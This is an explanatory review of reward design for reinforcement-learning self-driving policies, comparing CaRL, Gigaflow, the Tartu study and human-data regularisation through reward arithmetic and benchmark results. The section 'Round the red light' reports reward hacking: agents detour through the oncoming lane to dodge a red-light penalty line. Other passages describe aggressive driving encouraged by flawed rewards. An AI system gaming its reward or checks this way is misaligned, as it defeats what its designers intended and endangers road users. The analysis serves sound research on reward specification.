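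The soft factor for imminent collisions makes up for much of this. A single near miss halves the car's progress reward for the next 50 seconds, a loss of about 2.3 points. The car gains only 0.83 points by not waiting, so cutting in lowers its total reward even if it doesn't crash. In this example the factor discourages risky driving more than the collision penalty does, but it works only if a one-second forecast shows the danger. Jaeger and colleagues didn't test other values of the collision penalty, so it is unclear how many of CaRL's remaining crashes a larger one would prevent.

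### Aggressive driving in nuPlan

Results from the nuPlan simulator are more direct evidence that the deterrent can fail. Each simulation lasts exactly 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and after that point the car has no more progress to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained there drove aggressively to make short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions.

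They corrected this with a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends:

new reward = 0.4 × r + 0.6 × 100 / N

N is the number of simulation steps, which is 150. A car that completes its route and survives all 15 seconds still earns 100 points, but 60 of those points are now for surviving.

With the bonus, a car that stays parked collects 60 points. A car that crashes after half the time and half the route collects 30 for survival and 19.6 for progress, or 49.6 in total, so the reward now ranks the two drives as people would. But even very risky driving can still score higher on average than parking, as long as the car crashes in less than 79 percent of its attempts. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the ranking of the two drives reverses, because the one that ends in a crash is worth about 35 points and staying parked about 31.

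On nuPlan's standard test of 1,118 simulations, CaRL scored higher than the best earlier planner that relied on learning alone, but lower than a rule-based planner. A simulation scores 0 if it includes a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision. Otherwise, the score combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements and 90.6 when the traffic reacted to the car. The earlier learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1.

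CaRL scored 97.4 and 97.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. If a simulation with such a collision scores zero on this measure, that means about 30 collisions in 4.7 hours of driving. Some of them happen because the simulator's recorded pedestrians and vehicles don't react to the car. A replay of the human drivers' own routes in recorded traffic scored 98.8, so CaRL lost a little more than twice as many points as the replay.

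Jaeger and colleagues later raised both overall scores above those of the rule-based planner by doubling the training data and adding some reward terms instead of multiplying them, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. They don't recommend that reward in general, because in early CARLA runs it again produced cars that didn't drive. In nuPlan the agent can't avoid driving, because each car starts at the human driver's speed.

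### Products and sums in 2026

Other researchers have since adopted the idea of multiplying progress by quality factors. *CRAFT* (2026) improves existing driving policies with two rewards modelled on CaRL's terms. One scores simulated alternatives to the car's behaviour and includes a multiplier that falls when the car strays from its route, its lane centre or the lane's direction. The other mainly penalises clear mistakes, deducting 5 points for a collision and 2 for running a red light. It also counts a car as too slow if it moves at less than 2 m/s when it should go.

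*Beyond Policy Support*, the offline planner from October 2026, learns from about 745,000 recorded stretches of driving, without trial and error in a simulator. Most of the factors that scale its progress reward can't fall below 0.1, and the comfort factor can't fall below 0.5, so poor driving reduces that reward but never removes it. A plan that ends in a collision receives −5 points and forfeits all later reward. If one step at the speed limit counts as 1 point, a good plan is worth up to 27 points, more than five times the penalty for a crash in the next plan.

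This planner scored 91.3 in nuPlan with recorded traffic and 84.3 with reactive traffic. The same network trained only to imitate the recordings scored 89.8 and 82.4, so most of the planner's performance doesn't come from the reward. The gains are about as large as the variation between checkpoints of the same training run. The researchers also tested the planner on a full-size truck on a snow-covered track, where it followed other vehicles, handled overtaking and drove through curves. They describe these trials as qualitative evidence and give no collision rates.

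*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) still uses a sum, with terms for progress, lane position, heading and closeness to a target speed of 5 m/s. A stationary car loses about 5 points per step for missing that speed, so in 100 steps it loses about 500 points, the same as the penalty for a collision. However, an episode also ends if the car stays slow for too long.

*CORAL* (2026) includes traffic lights directly in its reward, which is also a sum. The agent gains points for stopping correctly at a red light and more for setting off again on green, with a large penalty for driving through on red. It also loses points for idling, which discourages it from sitting through a green light, but a long wait could again be penalized more than a crash.

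## Driving learned only from simulated traffic: Gigaflow and the Tartu study

CaRL learned to drive among vehicles that followed hand-written rules or repeated a recording. Self-play replaces those vehicles with copies of the policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy this way, without any recordings of human drivers. They built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors.

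Each road user starts at a random place on a map and has to reach a random goal, sometimes through up to three waypoints. The simulator makes these maps by stretching, shearing and mirroring eight CARLA maps into 128 variants. A single network controls every road user, from pedestrian-sized agents to large vehicles.

### A different reward for every driver

The table lists the main terms of Gigaflow's reward, where v is speed in m/s. The last column gives the values that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose for cautious driving.

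| Event or condition | Points | Range of α in training | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the goal | +1 | | |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −α | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −α per limit exceeded, each step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Driving against the lane's direction | −α × (1 + βv) per second | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
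| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Driving along the lane above 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second | | |

The factor β ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the cautious setting. The rest of the reward consists of small terms for lane position and elapsed time.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new reward coefficients for every agent and gives them to the policy as part of its observation, so one network learns a range of driving styles. An agent with a low red-light coefficient is more willing to run red lights, and a few agents will drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's coefficients, so a careful driver has to allow for reckless ones. After training, designers can choose a style by setting the coefficients, without training again. They can also adjust the size of the collision penalty this way, which they normally have to settle before training.

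This reward does better on the preference comparison than most of the earlier ones. If we ignore discounting and the small terms, and assume that a collision ends the drive, a car at the cautious setting earns 4 points for completing a drive with three waypoints and a goal. A car that crashes at 10 m/s after two waypoints gains 2 points and loses 4, so its score of −2 is below the 0 of a parked car. The reward still allows a lot of risk, because driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes in more than two thirds of its attempts. With α at 0, the same crash subtracts only 1 point, and the crashed car scores higher than the parked one. This is deliberate, because the collision coefficient is randomized to fill the roads with drivers of differing risk tolerance.

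Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also did two things to reduce how much reward a car loses by waiting. The penalty for elapsed time stops when the car is stationary, and no red light in training lasts longer than ten seconds. They say they limited the red lights because discounting makes the policy impatient. Their discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second time step, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of 4 points of future reward by about 0.13 points, well below the cautious red-light penalty of 1 point. A two-minute wait would lower it by 1.3 points, and running the light would then score higher. Training leaves out such long waits, and because the policy has no memory and reacts only to what it currently observes, it keeps waiting at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

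### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long self-play test, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before a car hit anything or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

Even a reward this tolerant of risk can lead to such a result, because a car that can reach its goals safely loses points in any crash. The test conditions were also favourable. Fifty vehicles shared each world, and all of them ran the same policy at its cautious setting. They made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and they perceived vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side than they were. The test removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and used CARLA's normal traffic lights. The smallest vehicles were 2 metres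 long and 1.5 metres wide, so no agent was the size of a pedestrian. Copies of a careful driver almost never hit one another under these conditions, but the test didn't measure how the policy copes with unfamiliar drivers.

The benchmarks are better evidence on that point because their traffic follows different rules. The policy was not trained on the benchmarks' scenarios or recordings.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
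|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

For the earlier CARLA results, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reran a hand-designed driver in their own set-up. They also devised the combined Waymax score because Waymax doesn't provide one. CaRL scored 90.6 on the same nuPlan test.

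The Gigaflow researchers watched every collision their policy had in nuPlan and Waymax and classified each one themselves. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and they blamed it for none of them. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. These scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds, so they don't test long drives.

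### The Tartu reward

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu followed the same approach, aiming to eventually put the policy in a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, compared with 136 km across Gigaflow's eight maps. Their two networks each have about 600,000 adjustable values, a tenth of Gigaflow's 6 million. One is a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and the other is a simpler design called Deep Sets.

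Most of the coefficients again vary between agents, and the policy receives its own agent's values as input. In the table, a step is 0.1 seconds, d is the distance in metres from the car's preferred position in the lane, and a is the car's angle to the lane.

| Event or condition | Points | Range of C in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
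| Hitting the road border | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light's stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in the lane | C × (0.05 × e^(0.5 − d) − d) per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Angle to the lane | C × [0.0025 × (1 − a/90°) + min(cos a, 0)] per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | 0.00025 × max(cos a, 0) per step | |

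The preferred position is up to 30 cm to either side of the lane centre, and the position term applies only when the angle is below 60 degrees. Half of the agents draw their position and angle coefficients from the lowest tenth of the range. A collision ends an agent's drive only if the agent's collision coefficient is at least 0.5.

For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every coefficient to its maximum. A collision at 10 m/s then subtracts 2 points, the most a drive can earn from all eight waypoints, so under this reward, too, a parked car scores higher than one that crashes halfway.

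The Transformer did far worse than Gigaflow overall on CARLA's routes, but not because of collisions. Each cell gives the Transformer's result, then Gigaflow's. Violations and collisions are presumably per kilometre.

| Routes | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 29 / 93 | 84% / 97% | 0.02 / 0.07 | 2.20 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.00 |
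| LAV | 17 / 99 | 80% / 99% | 0.04 / 0.00 | 3.66 / 0.00 | 2.13 / 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 / 92 | 67% / 99% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 2.82 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

### Round the red light

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car loses points for touching a red line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, and some cars drove around it through that lane, entering the junction on red without a penalty.

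Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and estimate that about 16 percent were this kind of reward hacking. In the other 84 percent, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. The training reward allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction when the light changes.

The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of whether the detour pays. Suppose that the car spends two seconds (20 steps) in the oncoming lane at more than 2.5 m/s, that the simulator measures its angle against that lane (180 degrees), and that it hits nothing. At the maximum coefficients the angle term costs

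20 × 0.025 × 1.0025 = 0.50 points

The car also fails to earn about 0.01 points for position, angle and movement. If it runs the red light instead, it loses 1 point, assuming the simulator applies the penalty once.

The lawful alternative is to wait, and a stationary car forgoes about 0.05 points a second, because waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The second column of the table gives the same calculation for an agent with every coefficient at the median of its training range.

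| | Maximum coefficients (tests) | Median coefficients (training) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the red line | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two seconds in the oncoming lane | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Wait that costs as much as the detour | 10 s | 1 s |

The detour loses less reward than running the light in both cases. For the median agent it also loses less than waiting for more than about a second, so a large share of the agents in training could earn more reward by taking it. At the test settings the detour should hardly ever be better than waiting, because no light in training stayed in one state for more than ten seconds. The cars in CARLA took it anyway. Since one network drives all the agents, a behavior that increases reward for most of them may have carried over to the strictest setting.

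Another possible explanation is that the simulator keeps measuring the angle and position against the car's own lane. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the car would then lose only 0.18 points for the detour at the maximum coefficients, and the detour would score higher than waiting whenever the wait was longer than three or four seconds. Neither estimate includes the risk of meeting an oncoming vehicle. At the test settings, a car that collides at 5 m/s loses 1.5 points and its drive ends.

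### Rules without a reward

The Tartu reward contains nothing about stop signs, right of way or pedestrian crossings. Leaving out stop signs was partly deliberate. The map doesn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated both as yield signs.

They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 percent, the car had nobody to give way to at the junction. In 24 percent, it did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, about 16 cases, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the violations would be harmless under a yield sign, but two of the Transformer's 15 vehicle collisions in CARLA came from failing to yield at a four-way stop.

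To test whether the yield lines had any effect, the researchers sent two vehicles towards the same junction or roundabout in 63 scenarios on the Tartu map, with a yield line in front of one of them. The vehicles never collided, but in 59 percent of the scenarios the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scenario. The policy had learned to negotiate who goes first without learning the rule that the vehicle at the yield line should wait. That works when the policy drives both vehicles, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

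The policy was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. When one stood waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14 percent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent and drove across in front in 15 percent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85 percent. But a car would also pass behind any other moving obstacle to avoid it. The policy's input doesn't include the type of each object, and the pedestrians in training follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so the policy had little opportunity to learn to yield to someone who is waiting.

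Moving into the correct lane before a turn was one convention the car learned without a specific reward. It changed lanes in time in 127 of the 128 scenarios that began in the wrong lane, although it often waited until one to three seconds before a left turn.

The reward has no term for speeding either. In Waymax, the Transformer covered 20 percent more distance than the human drivers in the recordings, and the Deep Sets model covered 37 percent more. The Gigaflow policy covered 7 percent more.

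### Reckless and careful agents

Because the coefficients are random, thousands of agents with different collision penalties drive on the same roads, so the effect of the penalty's size can also be studied. Sisask and colleagues found that in the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49 percent of collisions involved at least one agent with a collision coefficient below 0.1. If vehicles met at random, only 19 percent of pairs would include such an agent. Both agents had coefficients below 0.1 in 8 percent of collisions, compared with 1 percent of all pairs.

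When one of the two vehicles had a low coefficient, the other's coefficient made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash takes cooperation, so a careful driver has limited ability to prevent a crash with a reckless one. Raising the collision penalty for one car therefore probably won't reduce its crash rate in proportion.

The effect of the penalty for hitting the road border also levelled off. Agents with very low penalty coefficients left the road more often, but the rate stayed the same above 0.25. A car gains almost nothing by hitting the border, so even a modest penalty outweighs the benefit. The size of the penalty could matter over a wider range for risky manoeuvres that save time, such as cutting in.

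### Why the Tartu policies fall short

Sisask and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap to Gigaflow, and their evidence for them varies.

Model size is the explanation with the least support. The Tartu study proposes larger networks as future work, but size made little difference in its preliminary experiments. The amount of training differs even more. The Transformer gathered 57 years of driving experience and the Deep Sets model 630 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The Transformer completed more of its routes and had fewer collisions than the Deep Sets model despite having less experience, but the two architectures differ, so this comparison doesn't show what longer training would do for either one.

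Unfamiliar maps probably explain part of the gap. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies first saw those maps in the tests. The Tartu policies left their route in 45 percent of the scenarios and got stuck in 17 percent, sometimes in the middle of a tight turn that they had room to complete. In Waymax, where the maps were new to both, the scores were much closer, at 96.4 for the Transformer and 99.2 for Gigaflow. The Transformer still collided in 2.2 percent of scenarios there, five times Gigaflow's rate. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, but Gigaflow's results on real roads in Waymax and nuPlan suggest that this did little harm.

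Differences in the reward may explain the results at stop signs. The main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed list in its appendix includes a penalty for running red lights and none for stop signs. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict but couldn't resolve it.

The Tartu researchers are also puzzled that Gigaflow ran so few red lights, because as far as they know its traffic lights and penalty were very similar to theirs. The published reward terms don't explain the difference. Gigaflow's penalty for driving against the lane grows with speed, but for a two-second detour into the oncoming lane at 5 m/s it is only 0.30 points at the cautious setting, less than the 0.50 in Tartu, and a waypoint is worth four times as much. Gigaflow's stop lines may cover more of the road, or its much longer training may have produced a policy that follows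 its reward coefficients more closely.

Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This could wrongly penalize a car that entered lawfully and is still inside when the light changes. A longer stop line would also prevent the detour, but cars leaving the junction on that side would be treated as running the light unless the simulator checked their direction.

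They also suggest a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. *SHRED* (2026) instead changes how the pedestrians behave, by training them together with vehicles and cyclists, with a separate reward for each type. Sisask and colleagues can't write a reward for yielding at a line because they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. To teach yielding, they would add human driving data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

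### Self-play from camera images

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive the exact positions of nearby road users. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used self-play to train a policy that drives from camera images. Reinforcement learning would need too many steps to train the camera policy's large network directly, so they first used it to train a small teacher network on exact positions. The camera policy then learned to imitate the teacher in a simulator called Gigapixel, without receiving a reward itself.

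That reward copies most of Gigaflow's terms, but each drive has a single goal, worth 1 point. Also, a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light must stand still for the rest of the episode, as an obstacle to the others. At the cautious setting, a car that runs a red light therefore misses the goal as well as losing 1 point. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 4 points, and there are no waypoint rewards to offset it, so driving scores higher than parking only if the car crashes in fewer than one in five attempts. Under Gigaflow's reward, the limit is two in three. Making the car stand still wouldn't prevent a detour like the one in Tartu, however, if the simulator detects violations with the same kind of short line.

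Rowe and colleagues also penalize speeding, with the limit set slightly above the highest speed in the human recording of the same scene. This penalty is zero at the setting for careful driving. The goal is the place where the recording ends. The policy never imitates a human trajectory, but human driving still affects the reward through the speed limit and the goal.

In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets as camera images, the policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. Its collisions averaged 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating policy. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, it scored lower than the imitating policy, 21.6 to 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that it gave way to these vehicles and often got stuck, while the imitating policy drove fast enough to get away from them.

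## A minimal reward with half an hour of human driving

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human driving data, and in June 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much a designer would need. They kept the reward as simple as possible and relied on a small set of recorded human drives for everything the reward leaves out.

The reward is +1 when a car comes within 2 metres of its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The agents train by self-play in PufferDrive, on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each road user starts where its recorded counterpart started, and its goal is where that counterpart was when the recording ended. One training run covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

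### What the reward leaves open

This reward passes the preference comparison, because a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores −1. It still tolerates a lot of risk. If a collision forfeits the goal, and we ignore discounting, driving and parking have equal value when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 0

so p is 0.5. Driving is worthwhile at any success rate above 50 percent. On a 90-metre route, which takes nine seconds at 36 km/h, the indifference point is one collision per 135 metres. The limit may be looser still, because the paper counts arrivals even after a collision, which suggests that a car can drive on. One collision and an arrival then add up to 0, the same as staying parked.

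As with Gigaflow, the trained agents crash far less often than this limit allows. A more practical problem is that very different ways of driving earn the same reward, because the reward doesn't include lanes, speed, following distance or who goes first. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way may well reach its destination in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of one policy can also settle on conventions that human drivers don't share, as the Tartu policy did at yield lines.

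Discounting then favours the fastest of these styles. Suppose a car is four seconds from its goal and could wait two seconds for a gap in traffic to widen. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the goal is worth 0.67 points if the car goes now and 0.55 if it waits. If the car goes now and immediately collides, it misses out on the 0.67 points and receives a 1-point penalty. Going now scores higher unless the chance of a crash is above about 7 percent, or 12 percent if the car can still reach the goal after a collision.

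Agents trained without human data drive very fast and swerve around other road users. They finish their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, although the people in the recordings had up to nine seconds. In one published example, one of these agents drives through narrow gaps between moving vehicles, where an agent trained with human data waits for them to pass.

### A penalty for driving unlike a person

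The remedy has two stages. First, Cornelisse and colleagues train a network to imitate human driving. They use only the recordings of Waymo's own vehicle, driven by a human expert, because the tracks of surrounding traffic are noisier. From each recording they calculate how far the car moved and turned in every tenth of a second, and the network learns to predict these movements from the simulator's representation of what the driver could see. They use 200 recordings, which total 30 minutes and make up 0.04 percent of the dataset's training recordings.

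They then freeze this imitator and train the driving policy from scratch by self-play. PPO works by minimising a quantity called the loss, and they add a penalty to it:

loss = PPO loss + λ × average of D

D = sum over all actions of h(a) × ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the imitator chooses action a in a given situation, π(a) is the probability that the learned policy chooses it, and λ is 0.075. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and large when the policy almost never chooses an action that the imitator often chooses.

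Suppose that at a narrow gap the imitator brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2. A policy that does each half the time has a D of 0.19, which adds 0.014 to the loss. A policy that accelerates 99 percent of the time has a D of 3.2, which adds 0.24. So when two styles of driving earn about the same reward, the penalty pushes the policy toward the more human one. When the human-like action would lead to a crash, the reward lost by crashing can outweigh the penalty for choosing a different action.

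The average covers the situations that the learned policy gets into, not just those in the recordings. But the formula compares only the actions in each situation. The stronger remedy for the blocked on-ramp also compares how often each situation occurs.

### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 scenarios held out from training. In each, the policy drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it. A drive counted as successful if the car reached the goal without any collision or leaving the road.

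| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but it more than doubled the share of cars that left the road. The share of successful drives hardly changed. The main gain is that a larger share of the remaining failures are road exits or collisions that the other road user caused.

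The human recordings may explain some of the road exits. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' movements in the simulator, the car crossed a road edge in 0.8 percent of drives. When they rounded them to the choices available to the policy, the figure was 1.2 percent, close to the rates in the table. A policy that stays near human driving may be reproducing routes that pass very close to the mapped edge of the road.

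For comparison, the researchers tested SMART, a model that learns to predict traffic from recordings. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it caused a collision in 12.5 percent of scenarios. A version trained on the whole dataset, 52 days of recordings, still caused a collision in 1.6 percent.

### How hard the cars hit

The researchers also measured how much each at-fault collision changed the car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. When the policy was trained with human data, the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s and the largest fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The share of collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent.

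These figures don't fully agree. The paper also reports that 61.6 percent of the collisions without human data exceeded 5 mph. If both that and the 23.3 percent are right, the average must have been at least 2.4 m/s, not 2.10. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The measure also reflects little of the danger to people outside the car. It depends on the masses of both road users, which the formula sets at 1,500 kg for a typical car and 75 kg for a pedestrian. If the car hits a stationary vehicle of equal mass at 10 m/s, its velocity changes by 5.5 m/s. If it hits a pedestrian at the same speed, its velocity changes by only 0.5 m/s, so the collision counts as very mild.

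### How human the driving looks

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic by how closely its speeds, distances and positions on the road match the recordings. Adding 30 minutes of human data raised the policy's score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, despite causing more collisions. Resembling human drivers on average evidently doesn't make a model safe, because a small error at the wrong moment can cause a crash without changing the averages much.

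Most of the improvement came from slower driving. Without human data, the car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position along the route, and 2.4 metres to the side of it. With it, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The average drive lengthened from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. In the videos, the cars follow at a greater distance, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions more often.

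### Traffic that doesn't react

Replayed road users don't react, so some collisions are unavoidable, such as when a replayed car drives into the back of the tested car. This probably explains why, in the table, total collisions rose with ten minutes of human data even though at-fault collisions fell. Collisions for which the tested car was not to blame rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percent. A car that slows down more often is more likely to be hit from behind by a replayed car that can't slow down in response.

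A policy can also do well in this test by learning how replayed traffic behaves. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained against replayed traffic, instead of against copies of themselves, caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replay scenarios, a lower rate than any policy in the table. The rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 percent when these agents drove among copies of themselves.

The researchers tested the policies in reactive traffic using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They used the 200 scenarios in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. The table gives at-fault collision rates.

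| Human data | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Half an hour of human driving data helped less in reactive traffic, where the benefit was 1 percentage point instead of 2.3 and the share of successful drives stayed at 89 percent. Rule-based cars also don't behave like human drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far any of these results would carry over to real roads.

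### What human data can and can't correct

Trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the imitator successfully completed only 37 percent of its drives in replayed traffic, while the policy trained with it completed 97 percent. The policy therefore learns to reach goals and avoid crashes mainly from its own experience, and the human data influence how it does so. It is unclear exactly how training overcomes the imitator's mistakes, and the researchers don't know how much worse the imitator could get before the policy performed worse too.

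Human data are useful for settling what the reward doesn't specify, such as how fast to drive or how much room to leave. They are less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, and 200 nine-second clips contain even fewer, so the imitator's choice just before a crash is largely a guess. The penalty for a collision also remains 1 point, the same as the reward for arriving.

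The policy also can't learn from human behaviour whose cause it can't observe. Its inputs cover the road layout, nearby road users and its own goal, but not traffic lights or signs. When a recorded driver waits at a red light, the policy's inputs show only a car standing still on an open road. Human data alone would therefore not stop this policy from running red lights, even if they helped with the right-of-way problems in the Tartu study.

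The training also used human data beyond the half hour of driving. The starting positions, goals and road layouts came from up to 50,000 recordings, totaling 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers used only ten recordings but kept the 30 minutes of driving data, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7 to 14 percent. The training tasks are realistic from the start because each goal is a place that a road user actually reached within nine seconds.

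### Earlier combinations

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), from a team at Waymo, had already added reinforcement learning to imitation to make driving more robust in difficult scenarios. Cornelisse and colleagues cite it among hybrid methods that typically still depend mainly on large amounts of human data. Their own method relies mainly on reinforcement learning and uses little human data.

Self-play with a minimal reward had also produced capable drivers without imitating human data. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave agents 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.75 for each collision or road exit. On 10,000 held-out scenarios, 99.8 percent of the agents reached their goals, 0.44 percent collided and 0.31 percent left the road. These figures include agents that started next to their goals and had nothing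 to do. They also come from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, so they aren't comparable with the replay results above.

A collision didn't end a drive in that study. An agent that hit something once and then reached its goal earned 0.25 points, more than if it had stayed parked. Agents with distant goals tried to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes before the nine seconds ran out, so they collided more often. The researchers also warn that agents may instead learn to stay parked if they are penalized early in training. They recommend enough random exploration for the agents to reach some goals early on.

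In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding agents only for reaching a goal encourages unnatural acceleration. They compared each agent's choices with those of a large model trained on human traffic, using the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the 2026 formula. Their version mainly penalises actions people almost never take, while the 2026 formula mainly penalises leaving out actions people often take. Their method scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for an earlier method that used a simpler imitator.

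Chang and colleagues also found that they could remove the reward for reaching the goal. Realism was 0.74 with only the penalties for collisions and road exits and the comparison with the human model, and 0.73 when they kept the goal reward. With the penalties alone, a parked car would get the best possible score. The comparison with the human model gives the agents a reason to move, because the people in the recordings move.

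### A longer reward doesn't fix unfamiliar traffic

Designers could instead try to specify good driving in more detail. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple reward with a complex one by training a policy on each, using the same network and 100 billion steps of self-play per policy. Neither policy learned from human driving data. The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, tests policies against several kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenarios and 1,000 random ones.

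Both rewards give 1 point for reaching the goal. The simple one subtracts 0.5 points for leaving the road and 0.5 + 0.1v for a collision at a speed of v m/s. The complex one subtracts 3 points for leaving the road and 3 + 0.1v for a collision, and adds most of Gigaflow's terms for comfort, lane position, direction and time. At 10 m/s, a collision therefore subtracts 1.5 points under the simple reward and 4 under the complex one. If we ignore the small terms, driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes at that speed in more than 40 percent of attempts under the simple reward, or 20 percent under the complex one.

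The stricter, more complex reward didn't help the policy cope with unfamiliar drivers. Policies trained with either reward rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but caused them much more often in rule-based IDM traffic. With the simple reward, the policy caused collisions about ten times as often in IDM traffic, and that rate didn't fall steadily as training continued. The gap was larger with the complex reward.

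In further tests, the simple-reward policy's results depended heavily on how the other drivers behaved. A separate network, trained with varying reward coefficients as in Gigaflow, controls the aggressive and cautious traffic in the table.

| Other traffic | At-fault collisions, interactive scenarios | At-fault collisions, random scenarios | Goals reached, interactive scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
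| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 0.8% | 96.2% |
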